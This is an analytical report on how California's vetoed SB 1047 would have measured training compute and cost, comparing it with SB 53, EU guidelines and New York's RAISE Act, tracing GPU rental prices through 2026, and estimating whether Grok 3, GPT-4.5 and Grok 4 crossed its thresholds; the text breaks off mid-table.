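The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, proposes in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that testing every version would be very expensive and give regulators little additional information. SB 1047 has no such provision.

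### Low-precision arithmetic and repeated calculations

Under the bill, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise and takes a chip less time. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends equal counting, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capabilities. Equal counting arguably overstates the size of a low-precision run, since each operation involves less work.

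Switching to a lower precision leaves the count about the same for a model with the same parameters and data, but the same chips can perform more operations per second. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 989 trillion in 16-bit. A developer with a fixed number of chips could therefore reach 10^26 sooner and at a lower cost.

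It is less clear whether repeated calculations count. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which developers often discard to save memory and recalculate later. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the work from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. A training run of 8×10^25 operations by the usual formula would then take about 1.07×10^26. Under a literal reading of the bill, all of these operations would count, because the chips perform them during training. The Forum would exclude the repeated ones because they save memory without making the model more capable.

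### How later rules count

Post-training counts under SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no cost trigger. The count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The example model, with 8×10^25 operations of pre-training and 4×10^25 of post-training, is therefore over the threshold. Lawyers could argue from this that SB 1047 also counted post-training and the legislature only clarified the earlier phrase, or that SB 1047 did not count it and the legislature added it.

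The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models explain in more detail how to measure compute against the EU's threshold of 10^25. As a general rule, developers must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table compares the guidelines with the two California texts. SB 1047 is unclear on this point, so its column gives the most natural reading.

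| Computation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the original developer | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Probably excluded | Not addressed | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training a teacher model | Probably excluded | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Failed experiments | Probably excluded | Not addressed | Excluded |
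| Training of models whose weights the developer merges | Probably counts | Not addressed | Counts |
| Low-precision operations | One each | One each | One each |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Unclear | Not addressed | Excluded |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The guidelines exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A model reported at 9×10^25 could therefore have a true total of about 1.2×10^26, so the same tolerance in SB 1047 would have allowed some models above the threshold to be reported as below it.

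The EU also treats modified models differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, that is close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25. For one trained with 5×10^26, the EU threshold would rise to about 1.7×10^26, while SB 1047's would stay the same. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

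New York first handled some of these questions differently. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, based a model's compute cost on "the final training run" (New York State Senate text), which left out the cost of experiments. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to the National Law Review.

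New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a count that starts with the original training run and adds later work on the model, as SB 53's does. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from the Office of Representative Trahan, uses almost the same words as SB 53.

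## When a training run costs more than $100 million

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still have escaped SB 1047 if that much computing cost $100 million or less at average cloud prices. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, so checking the cost trigger means converting operations into hours and hours into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

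The part in brackets is the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour. Denain and Wu used the same formula to estimate what companies spent on final training runs.

### The break-even price

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H100 was still Nvidia's only practical chip for the largest training runs in mid-2025. The H100's peak speed is 9.89×10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.42×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $140 million. The cost falls to $100 million at $1.42 per GPU-hour. Below that price, a run just over the compute trigger would not have met the cost trigger.

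The break-even price depends heavily on the chip and the number format. The B200 in the table is a Blackwell chip, from the Nvidia generation after the H100.

| Chip and format | Peak operations per second | Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^26 | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.12×10^14 | 40% | 223 million | $0.45 |
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89×10^14 | 40% | 70 million | $1.42 |
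| H100, 16-bit | 9.89×10^14 | 54% | 52 million | $1.92 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98×10^15 | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25×10^15 | 40% | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5×10^15 | 40% | 15 million | $6.48 |

The 54% in the third row is the utilisation that SemiAnalysis measured in December 2024 when training a model the size of GPT-3 on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation on the same chips was 34% in January 2024, and the whole improvement came from better software. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, it would have cut the cost of 10^26 operations from $165 million to $104 million. A frontier run on tens of thousands of chips may have lower utilisation.

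In the same tests, utilisation was 39.5% in 8-bit arithmetic, so switching from 16-bit made the chips about 1.5 times as fast in practice, even though it doubles their peak speed. Developers of closed models rarely disclose which format they use. In Denain and Wu's sample of models from MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax-M2 used 8-bit training.

Reinforcement learning raises the cost per operation because it uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5–20% for it. Suppose a model used 8×10^25 operations for pre-training at 40% utilisation and 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning at 10%. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at $2 an hour, pre-training would cost $112 million and reinforcement learning $225 million, even though reinforcement learning accounts for only a third of the operations. If both stages counted, a reasoning model that passed the compute trigger would usually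 have passed the cost trigger too.

### Why the two triggers nearly coincided in 2024

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of 10^26 operations in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He got $69 million for H100s running in 8-bit arithmetic at $2 an hour, and $119 million for the older A100s at $0.80 an hour and an optimistic 60% utilisation. He then multiplied the H100 figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, to get $104 million.

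These figures lie on both sides of $100 million, so in 2024 a training run that met one of the bill's two triggers would have come close to meeting the other. Which trigger decided a close case would have depended on details such as numerical precision. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer would have passed the cost trigger first, and the compute trigger would have determined whether the bill covered the model. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same money buys 1.4×10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2×10^26 would have passed the compute trigger but been exempt because it cost less than $100 million.

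The bill does not make clear whether Clark's allowance for mishaps counts toward the cost trigger. The trigger applies to the cost of the "quantity of computing power" used in training, which could mean all the hours rented or only the productive ones. If a cluster sits idle for a week during repairs, the developer pays for the hours but performs no operations. A 1.5-fold difference in cost is enough to determine whether an 8-bit run meets the trigger.

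### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

Anyone writing the bill in 2024 could reasonably have expected computing to keep getting cheaper. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the cost of the same hardware performance had been falling 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $140 million at the end of 2024 would have cost about $100 million a year later.

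H100 prices followed that path for a while. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the history of a composite price index, which averages prices across the market with extra weight on the largest cloud companies. It also gives the 25th to 75th percentile range of contract prices. The contracts appear to be for one year, since the midpoints of the ranges match the firm's one-year prices elsewhere. The table shows what 10^26 operations would have cost, in millions of dollars, at these prices and 40% utilisation.

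| Period | Composite price | 16-bit cost | 8-bit cost | Contract price | 16-bit cost at midpoint | 8-bit cost at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $5.78 | 406 | 203 | $2.50–3.10 | 197 | **98** |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | $4.77 | 335 | 167 | $2.20–2.50 | 165 | **82** |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $3.91 | 275 | 137 | $1.90–2.10 | 140 | **70** |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $3.34 | 235 | 117 | $1.80–2.10 | 137 | **68** |
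| October 2025 | $2.84 | 199 | **99.7** | $1.45–1.95 | 119 | **60** |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | 197 | **98** | $2.00–2.70 | 165 | **82** |

Bold figures are below $100 million. The composite index halved between early 2024 and late 2025, then levelled off. Contract prices fell more slowly and then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40% even though the chip had been on the market for more than three years. From February 2026, cloud companies had no H100s left to rent on demand (by the hour, without a contract).

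Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose even more. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later on the Ornn Compute Price Index. SemiAnalysis' index had it at $3.68 in April. By November 2026, the median on-demand price among the providers tracked in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* was $7.99. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the end of that month.

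Performing 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic on B200s would have cost about $71 million in early March 2026, $153 million by mid-April and $247 million at Sarı's November price. Even an 8-bit run would have cost $123 million at that last price. Newer chips perform more operations per hour, but their rental prices rose enough in 2026 to outweigh that advantage.

### When a run just above 10^26 fell below $100 million

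The date when the training run's cost fell below $100 million depends on the prices used. At contract prices, a run in 8-bit arithmetic would have cost less than $100 million from about the beginning of 2024, before the bill passed. At composite index prices, which seem closer to an "average market price", the same run would have cost $98 million in July 2025, $102 million in August and September, and just under $100 million in October.

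For 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, the cost of the run never fell below $100 million between 2024 and early 2026. It came closest in the last quarter of 2025, when the cheapest 25% of contracts cost $1.45 an hour or less. At $1.45, the run would have cost $102 million. At 54% utilisation and the midpoint of contract prices, it would have cost less than $100 million from about July 2025 to January 2026, and more than $100 million again from February.

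The inflation adjustment would have changed little. Assuming 3% inflation a year, the threshold would have risen to $103 million in 2026 and about $106 million in 2027. For H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the first year's increase would have raised the break-even price from $1.42 to $1.47. Contract prices moved by far more than that in a single quarter. The adjustment would also have followed consumer prices, which have little to do with the price of renting AI chips.

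The models released in 2024 and 2025 began training when H100s were expensive or moderately cheap. For most of them, a run over 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million, so whether the bill would have covered them depends on the compute trigger. The exceptions would be models trained in 8-bit arithmetic with between 10^26 and 2×10^26 operations.

### Market price and actual spending

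The bill's notional price is often far from what a developer spends. Cottier and colleagues estimate training costs in two ways and prefer the amortised cost, which is the value that the hardware loses during the training run plus the cost of electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year because better ones keep arriving. A new chip that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would lose about $1.47 in value per hour. For GPT-4, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, but the amortised cost of the training run was only about $40 million.

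Cottier and colleagues' second method multiplies GPU-hours by a cloud price. They look up the chip's price at the developer's most likely provider, such as Microsoft's cloud for OpenAI, on the date nearest to when the developer probably acquired the hardware. By default, they use the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the public prices. On average, the results are about twice as high as the first method's. The second method resembles the bill's test more closely, but SB 1047 would have used an average across the market at the start of training, whereas they use one provider's price.

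Cottier and colleagues checked both methods against two older models whose developers had published their costs. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000, compared with about $2 million implied by the developers' records. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the final run probably cost about $1.2 million, which lies between the two estimates. Both models are tiny by current standards, but the comparison suggests that neither method is reliable to better than about a factor of two. For amortised costs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate when the developer used GPUs.

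The two methods differ most for Google, which trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Google rents some of them out through its cloud but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 cost $2,203 to manufacture, and that a GPU with the same performance would have sold for $12,119. They use a figure in between, about $5,200. On that basis, Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost about $30 million to train. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) reported the AI Index's estimate of $191 million. SB 1047 would have required Google to use a market price, even though Google itself sets TPU rental prices. Google might have argued for the price of comparable Nvidia chips instead, and the bill has no rule for choosing between the two.

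Cost estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B show a similar gap. Epoch AI lists an amortised cost of $50 million, while the AI Index estimated $170 million, according to Tom's Hardware. At 40% utilisation, the higher figure is about $6.40 per GPU-hour, roughly the level of SemiAnalysis' composite index in late 2023 and early 2024. Both Llama and Gemini Ultra would therefore have passed the bill's $100 million threshold at the cloud prices of the time, though neither came near 10^26 operations.

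Other expenses, including salaries and probably experiments, would not have counted toward the bill's cost trigger. Across four models that Cottier and colleagues examined, researchers' pay and equity made up 29–49% of the total cost of development, and energy only 2–6%. They estimate that hardware for the whole development of GPT-4, including experiments, cost $90 million, before staff. This may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) recounts. His remark doesn't show that GPT-4 would have passed the trigger, because his figure may include expenses the bill would have excluded.

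Reports of large computing deals are even harder to use. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* explains that the press could describe the same one-gigawatt data centre as costing $10 billion, $30 billion, $45 billion or $60 billion. The lowest figure could be the cost of the buildings and power supply, or a year's rent. The highest is the total value of a five-year contract, and none of the four is the price of a particular training run.

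Epoch AI's more recent estimates are closer to the bill's measure. To estimate OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI converted operations to dollars for most models. It had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its operations, so for that model it multiplied the likely number of H100s by the likely training time and a price of $1.50–3 an hour. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost in two ways, once from a rental price of $1.90–2.20 an hour and once from depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. The agreement suggests that by 2025 the rental price of an H100 was close to the cost of owning one. But both calculations use the same estimate of GPU-hours, which relies on vague statements from xAI, so their agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

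### Could a developer have chosen a convenient price?

The enrolled text let the developer assess the cost, so companies might have looked for a price that kept them under $100 million. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 an hour at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft. At those prices and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost from $105 million to $490 million in 16-bit arithmetic, and from $52 million to $245 million in 8-bit.

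The bill required an average, so a developer could not simply have picked Vast.ai's price, but it did not say which prices to average. Cloud companies offer the same chip on demand, under contracts of different lengths, and as "spot" capacity that they can take back at short notice. Sarı found that spot prices for chips of the H100's generation were typically 46% below on-demand prices in November 2026. A company would have trouble arguing that the price of interruptible capacity represents the market for a training run that lasts months. The price of a one-year contract is much easier to defend, since large developers rent chips that way.

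Whether a training run would have exceeded the cost threshold can depend on which average rental price is used. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations would have cost $96 million at the first price and $124 million at the second, compared with an inflation-adjusted threshold of about $103 million. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have cost well over the threshold at either price.

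A developer might also have tried to calculate the cost at a chip's peak speed, arguing that the bill bases the cost on operations and does not mention utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cut the calculated cost of 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic to $56 million. This argument is weak because nobody can buy cloud computing at that price per operation, and the developer's assessment of the cost had to be reasonable.

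So the worry is justified, but only for a narrow band of models. In October 2025, when contract prices were near their lowest, $100 million bought about 1.7×10^26 operations on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic at the midpoint price, and about 2×10^26 at the low end of the price range. Training a model with more than 2×10^26 operations on H100s in 2024 or 2025 would have cost more than $100 million at any plausible price.

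Honest developers would have had trouble with the test as well. The price of compute was fixed on the first day of training, but the number of GPU-hours depends on utilisation, which the developer can only predict. Hardware failures could push a run budgeted at $95 million to $110 million. By then the developer could no longer have met the duties that applied before training, unless it had prepared for them anyway.

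### The Assembly committee's warning

Critics feared that the bill would burden start-ups. In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the fixed $100 million threshold was "baked into the definition". The legal blog Inside Global Tech likewise describes the threshold as a way to exclude small companies' models.

The committee pointed out the drawback that the threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action" if dangerous models became cheap enough to fall below the cost trigger. At SemiAnalysis' composite price for December 2025, $100 million bought about 5×10^25 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1×10^26 in 8-bit, so lowering the compute trigger below those levels would not have covered any more models.

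The committee was right about how the definition worked, but prices did not keep falling as it assumed. For 8-bit training at contract prices, the cost of 10^26 operations had already dropped below $100 million when the committee published its analysis. For 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, it had still not dropped that far by March 2026, and chip rental prices then rose. At Sarı's November 2026 price for a B200, $103 million would have bought only about 4×10^25 16-bit operations, so the compute trigger would again have been harder to reach. A chip shortage would have preserved the bill's coverage for a time, but a later glut could have reduced it just as quickly, without any vote or regulation.

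## The first models to cross: from none in 2024 to Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

No model released in 2024 appears to have used more than 10^26 training operations. Three models released in 2025 very probably did: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training each one would also have cost far more than $100 million at cloud prices, so all three would have been covered models under SB 1047. GPT-4.5 is the least certain, because one published estimate puts it below 10^26 operations.

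### The largest models of 2024

These are the six models available in 2024 with the highest figures on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations:

| Model | Developer and date | Estimate | Main evidence | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | Test scores and guesses about hardware | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, May 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Test scores | 2.6 |
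| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Meta's own figure | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | 3.65×10^25 | Test scores | 2.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), August 2024 | 3.6×10^25 | Test scores | 2.8 |
| Grok-2 | xAI, August 2024 | 2.96×10^25 | xAI's comparisons with other models | 3.4 |

The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the closest to the threshold and one of the least reliable. *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for training, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have taken about 92 days to perform 5×10^25 operations and about 185 days to reach the threshold of 10^26. Google could have trained the model for that long, but there is no public evidence that it did.

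The researchers had to estimate GPT-4o's training compute from test scores alone, and arrived at 3.8×10^25 operations. If the error is as large as in Epoch AI's own trial of that method, there is about a one-in-six chance that the true figure was above 10^26. The researchers seem to have been more confident that it was lower. In a later study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the 10th percentile for GPT-4o at 10^25 operations and the 90th at 5×10^25.

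Some independent evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it cost "a few $10M's to train". With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.1×10^25 operations, while 10^26 would cost $140 million. Amodei also wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, so there was no teacher model whose compute might have counted towards the threshold.

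Few companies had clusters large enough to pass 10^26 operations quickly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which would have taken about six months to reach that total at 40% utilisation. Reaching it in three months would have needed about 32,000 H100s.

Epoch AI has no operation count for o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that training the reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as training their base models, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o used 5×10^25 operations and o1's extra training added 30%, the total would be 6.5×10^25, well below the threshold.

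Video generators are harder to rule out. For Sora Turbo, which OpenAI released in December 2024, the same study gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The upper figure is the 90th percentile, which implies about a 10% chance that Sora Turbo was over the compute trigger. Google's Veo 2, from the same month, has no numerical estimate.

### Claims in 2024 that no model was covered

The bill's sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that it applied only to models "larger than any in existence today". The estimates above support this claim. However, the sponsors were partly describing an early draft, which also covered "other models with similar capabilities" and so could have covered a later model no larger than those of 2024.

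In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the compute threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, citing an article on Llama 3 published by Factorial Funds. The committee was right that the bill covered no existing model, but it probably overestimated the gap. On Epoch AI's figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was at half the threshold, and GPT-4o, released a month before the committee's analysis, was at more than a third. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would close a twofold gap in six months and a tenfold gap in 20 months.

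*Large-Scale AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2024), last updated on 22 October, a few weeks after the veto, reached the same conclusion. Epoch AI believed that no model in its dataset exceeded 10^26 operations, and expected the largest models to do so in 2024 or 2025. It stated this less firmly for the 94 models whose training compute was unconfirmed.

All of these statements were about publicly known models. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, before the committee published its analysis. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of the size Epoch AI considers likely would have passed 10^26 operations in 29 to 73 days. An unfinished, unannounced model large enough to meet the bill's compute trigger therefore probably existed before the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August.

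### Grok 3

xAI unveiled Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The estimate is 4.64×10^26, and the researchers based it on the size of xAI's cluster and on the company's comparison of Grok 3 with Grok-2.

The cluster is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 100,000 chips when it came online in September 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch, dates the end of pre-training to early January 2025. This leaves about four months at most. If xAI used all 100,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

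100,000 × 7.8 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.1×10^26

A run of 120 days would give 4.1×10^26 operations. To reach 4.64×10^26 between 1 September and 5 January, xAI would have needed about 43% utilisation the whole time. That rate is realistic for a large run, but it leaves no time to set up the cluster or for interruptions. The model may have received the rest of its compute later. xAI wrote in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) that training was still going on at release, and R&D World reports that a second construction phase doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips.

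xAI's comparisons with Grok-2 give a similar range. Musk wrote that pre-training had used ten times as much compute as Grok-2, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI's researchers gave a multiple of 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Epoch AI used a multiple of about 15. The table shows how much difference these choices make.

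| Basis for the estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| 10 times the estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 10 times the estimate for Grok-2 | 3.0×10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% | 3.1×10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 120 days at 40% | 4.1×10^26 |
| 15 times the estimate for Grok-2 | 4.4×10^26 |
| Epoch AI's published figure | 4.6×10^26 |

The first row is a low estimate. xAI said it used more compute for Grok-2 than OpenAI used for GPT-4, so ten times GPT-4's compute should be less than ten times Grok-2's.

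The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI derived its Grok-2 figure from xAI's comparisons of that model with GPT-4 and Grok 3. An error in one Grok estimate can therefore carry over to the other. xAI's announcement adds little, since the company claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models" without naming them.

A figure near 3×10^26 operations is probably the safer estimate, because it fits both Musk's multiple of ten and a three-month run. That is still three times the compute threshold. To stay below 10^26, xAI would have had to train Grok 3 on the original cluster for less than 30 days at 40% utilisation, or the equivalent, such as four months at under 10%.

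The training cost is also well above the bill's $100 million threshold. At 40% utilisation, 3×10^26 operations take about 211 million GPU-hours on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour, roughly the price of a one-year contract in late 2024, the cost is about $420 million. With Epoch AI's higher compute estimate, it would be about $650 million. If xAI had trained the model in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the lower cost would halve to $210 million.

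### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, on 27 February 2025, ten days after xAI unveiled Grok 3. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI originally meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad leap in performance people would have expected from that name.

Epoch AI has published conflicting evidence on whether GPT-4.5 crossed the compute trigger. Its list of large models gives 6.4×10^25 operations, which is below the trigger, but that figure is inferred from test scores. Its study of OpenAI's spending suggests a total above the trigger, based on an estimate of how many chips the company used and for how long. That estimate draws on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another organisation's estimate of the cluster's size. The researchers think the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

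The study gives a low figure (the 10th percentile) and a high figure (the 90th) for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. The table combines the three low figures into one estimate and the three high figures into another. The middle column uses the geometric mean of the low and high figures for each quantity.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
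| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $392 million | $1.2 billion |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 1.2×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 |
| Utilisation needed to pass 10^26 | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| Utilisation implied by 6.4×10^25 | 21% | 10% | 5% |

GPT-4.5 would have passed the $100 million cost threshold even in the low case of 86 million GPU-hours. Those hours would have cost $190 million at $2.20 each, the low end of contract prices when the run probably began. The run would have stayed below the threshold only at a price under $1.16 an hour.

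The compute trigger is less certain. With the low figures for cluster size and run length, GPT-4.5 passes 10^26 operations only if utilisation was above about 33%, and large runs typically reach 30–50%. The model could therefore have stayed below the threshold, but this is unlikely. If cluster size and run length were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that both were at or below their low figures.

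A rough calculation can combine these uncertainties by treating the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation as independent, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If there is an 80% chance that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the chance that GPT-4.5 used less than 10^26 operations is about 2%. If the 80% range is instead 20–45%, the chance rises to about 10%. Both estimates assume that the researchers identified the right cluster and that OpenAI used all of it for this model.

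The lower range for utilisation may be more realistic. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute available. Chips in different clusters exchange data more slowly, which tends to reduce utilisation. But training across several clusters could also mean that OpenAI used chips outside the Arizona site, in which case the model used more compute than the table suggests.

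The hardware evidence deserves more weight than the test scores. Benchmark imputation assumes that a model performs about as well as others trained with similar compute. If a model performs worse than that, the method will underestimate its compute, and the former employees' account suggests that this happened with GPT-4.5. Even without the hardware evidence, GPT-4.5 would be over the threshold if the estimate of 6.4×10^25 were too low by a factor of 1.6, which is less than the method's average error.

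Epoch AI's researchers also trusted the hardware evidence more, but they did not revise the figure on their list to match. In a September 2025 article, they put the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at about $200 million, though a footnote gave its cost as slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million buys 1.4×10^26 operations and $500 million buys 3.6×10^26, so GPT-4.5 would be over the threshold at either figure.

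Other evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 is a very large model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports estimates that it used about ten times GPT-4's compute, with roughly five times as many parameters and twice as much data. That would be about 2.1×10^26 operations, although the estimates are not based on figures released by OpenAI. The notes in *GPT 4.5* list OpenAI's developer prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Prices also reflect profit margins and demand, but a fifteenfold difference in input prices would be hard to explain if the two models were about the same size.

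GPT-4.5 would therefore very probably have been a covered model. Although Grok 3 was released first, GPT-4.5 may have been the first model to pass 10^26 operations, since OpenAI seems to have finished training it at about the time xAI's cluster came online.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. In a separate study of the resources that went into the model, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. The researchers started from what they knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up its training.

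The operation count and the chip-hours are hard to reconcile. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million H100-hours would produce about 8.8×10^26 operations, so a total of 5×10^26 requires 57% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5×10^26. Reaching 5×10^26 would be easier if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, but the company has not disclosed which format it used.

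Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, 4.64×10^26 FLOP, has a similar problem. At 40% utilisation, that much compute would take 326 million H100-hours, considerably more than the estimate for the larger Grok 4. This is another reason to prefer a figure near 3×10^26 FLOP, which would take about 211 million.

Reinforcement learning makes the estimate for Grok 4 more uncertain. xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". This could mean as many operations as in pre-training or only as many chip-hours. The second would mean far fewer operations, because reinforcement learning performs fewer per chip-hour. If half of the 246 million chip-hours went to pre-training at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be about 2.2×10^26 operations.

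xAI also reported a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of its training. It did not explain whether the chips performed more operations per hour or the model learned more from each operation. Only the first would raise the count under the bill.

There is little doubt that Grok 4 would have been covered. Its training used 246 million H100-hours, which exceeds 10^26 operations if average utilisation was above about 11%. It would have met the cost trigger at any rental price above $0.41 per H100-hour. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, the maximum fine for a violation that caused harm would have been $49 million for the first and $147 million for any later one. The bill allowed such fines only for violations from 1 January 2026.

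### Grok 4 under the fine-tuning trigger

xAI may not have pre-trained a new base model for Grok 4. A slide at the launch suggested that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had received the same amount of pre-training, which would be the case if xAI reused the base model and added much more reinforcement learning. If so, the fine-tuning trigger, with its thresholds of 3×10^25 operations and $10 million, becomes relevant.

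Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, but the bill's definition of fine-tuning also requires "additional data". xAI wrote that it had greatly expanded its collection of problems with checkable answers, from mainly mathematics and coding to many other fields. These problems are additional data in any ordinary sense, so the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 would probably have counted as fine-tuning.

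Whether it used enough operations depends on what "pretraining scale" meant:

| Assumption about the reinforcement learning | Operations | At least 3×10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| As many operations as a 3×10^26 pre-training run | 3×10^26 | Yes |
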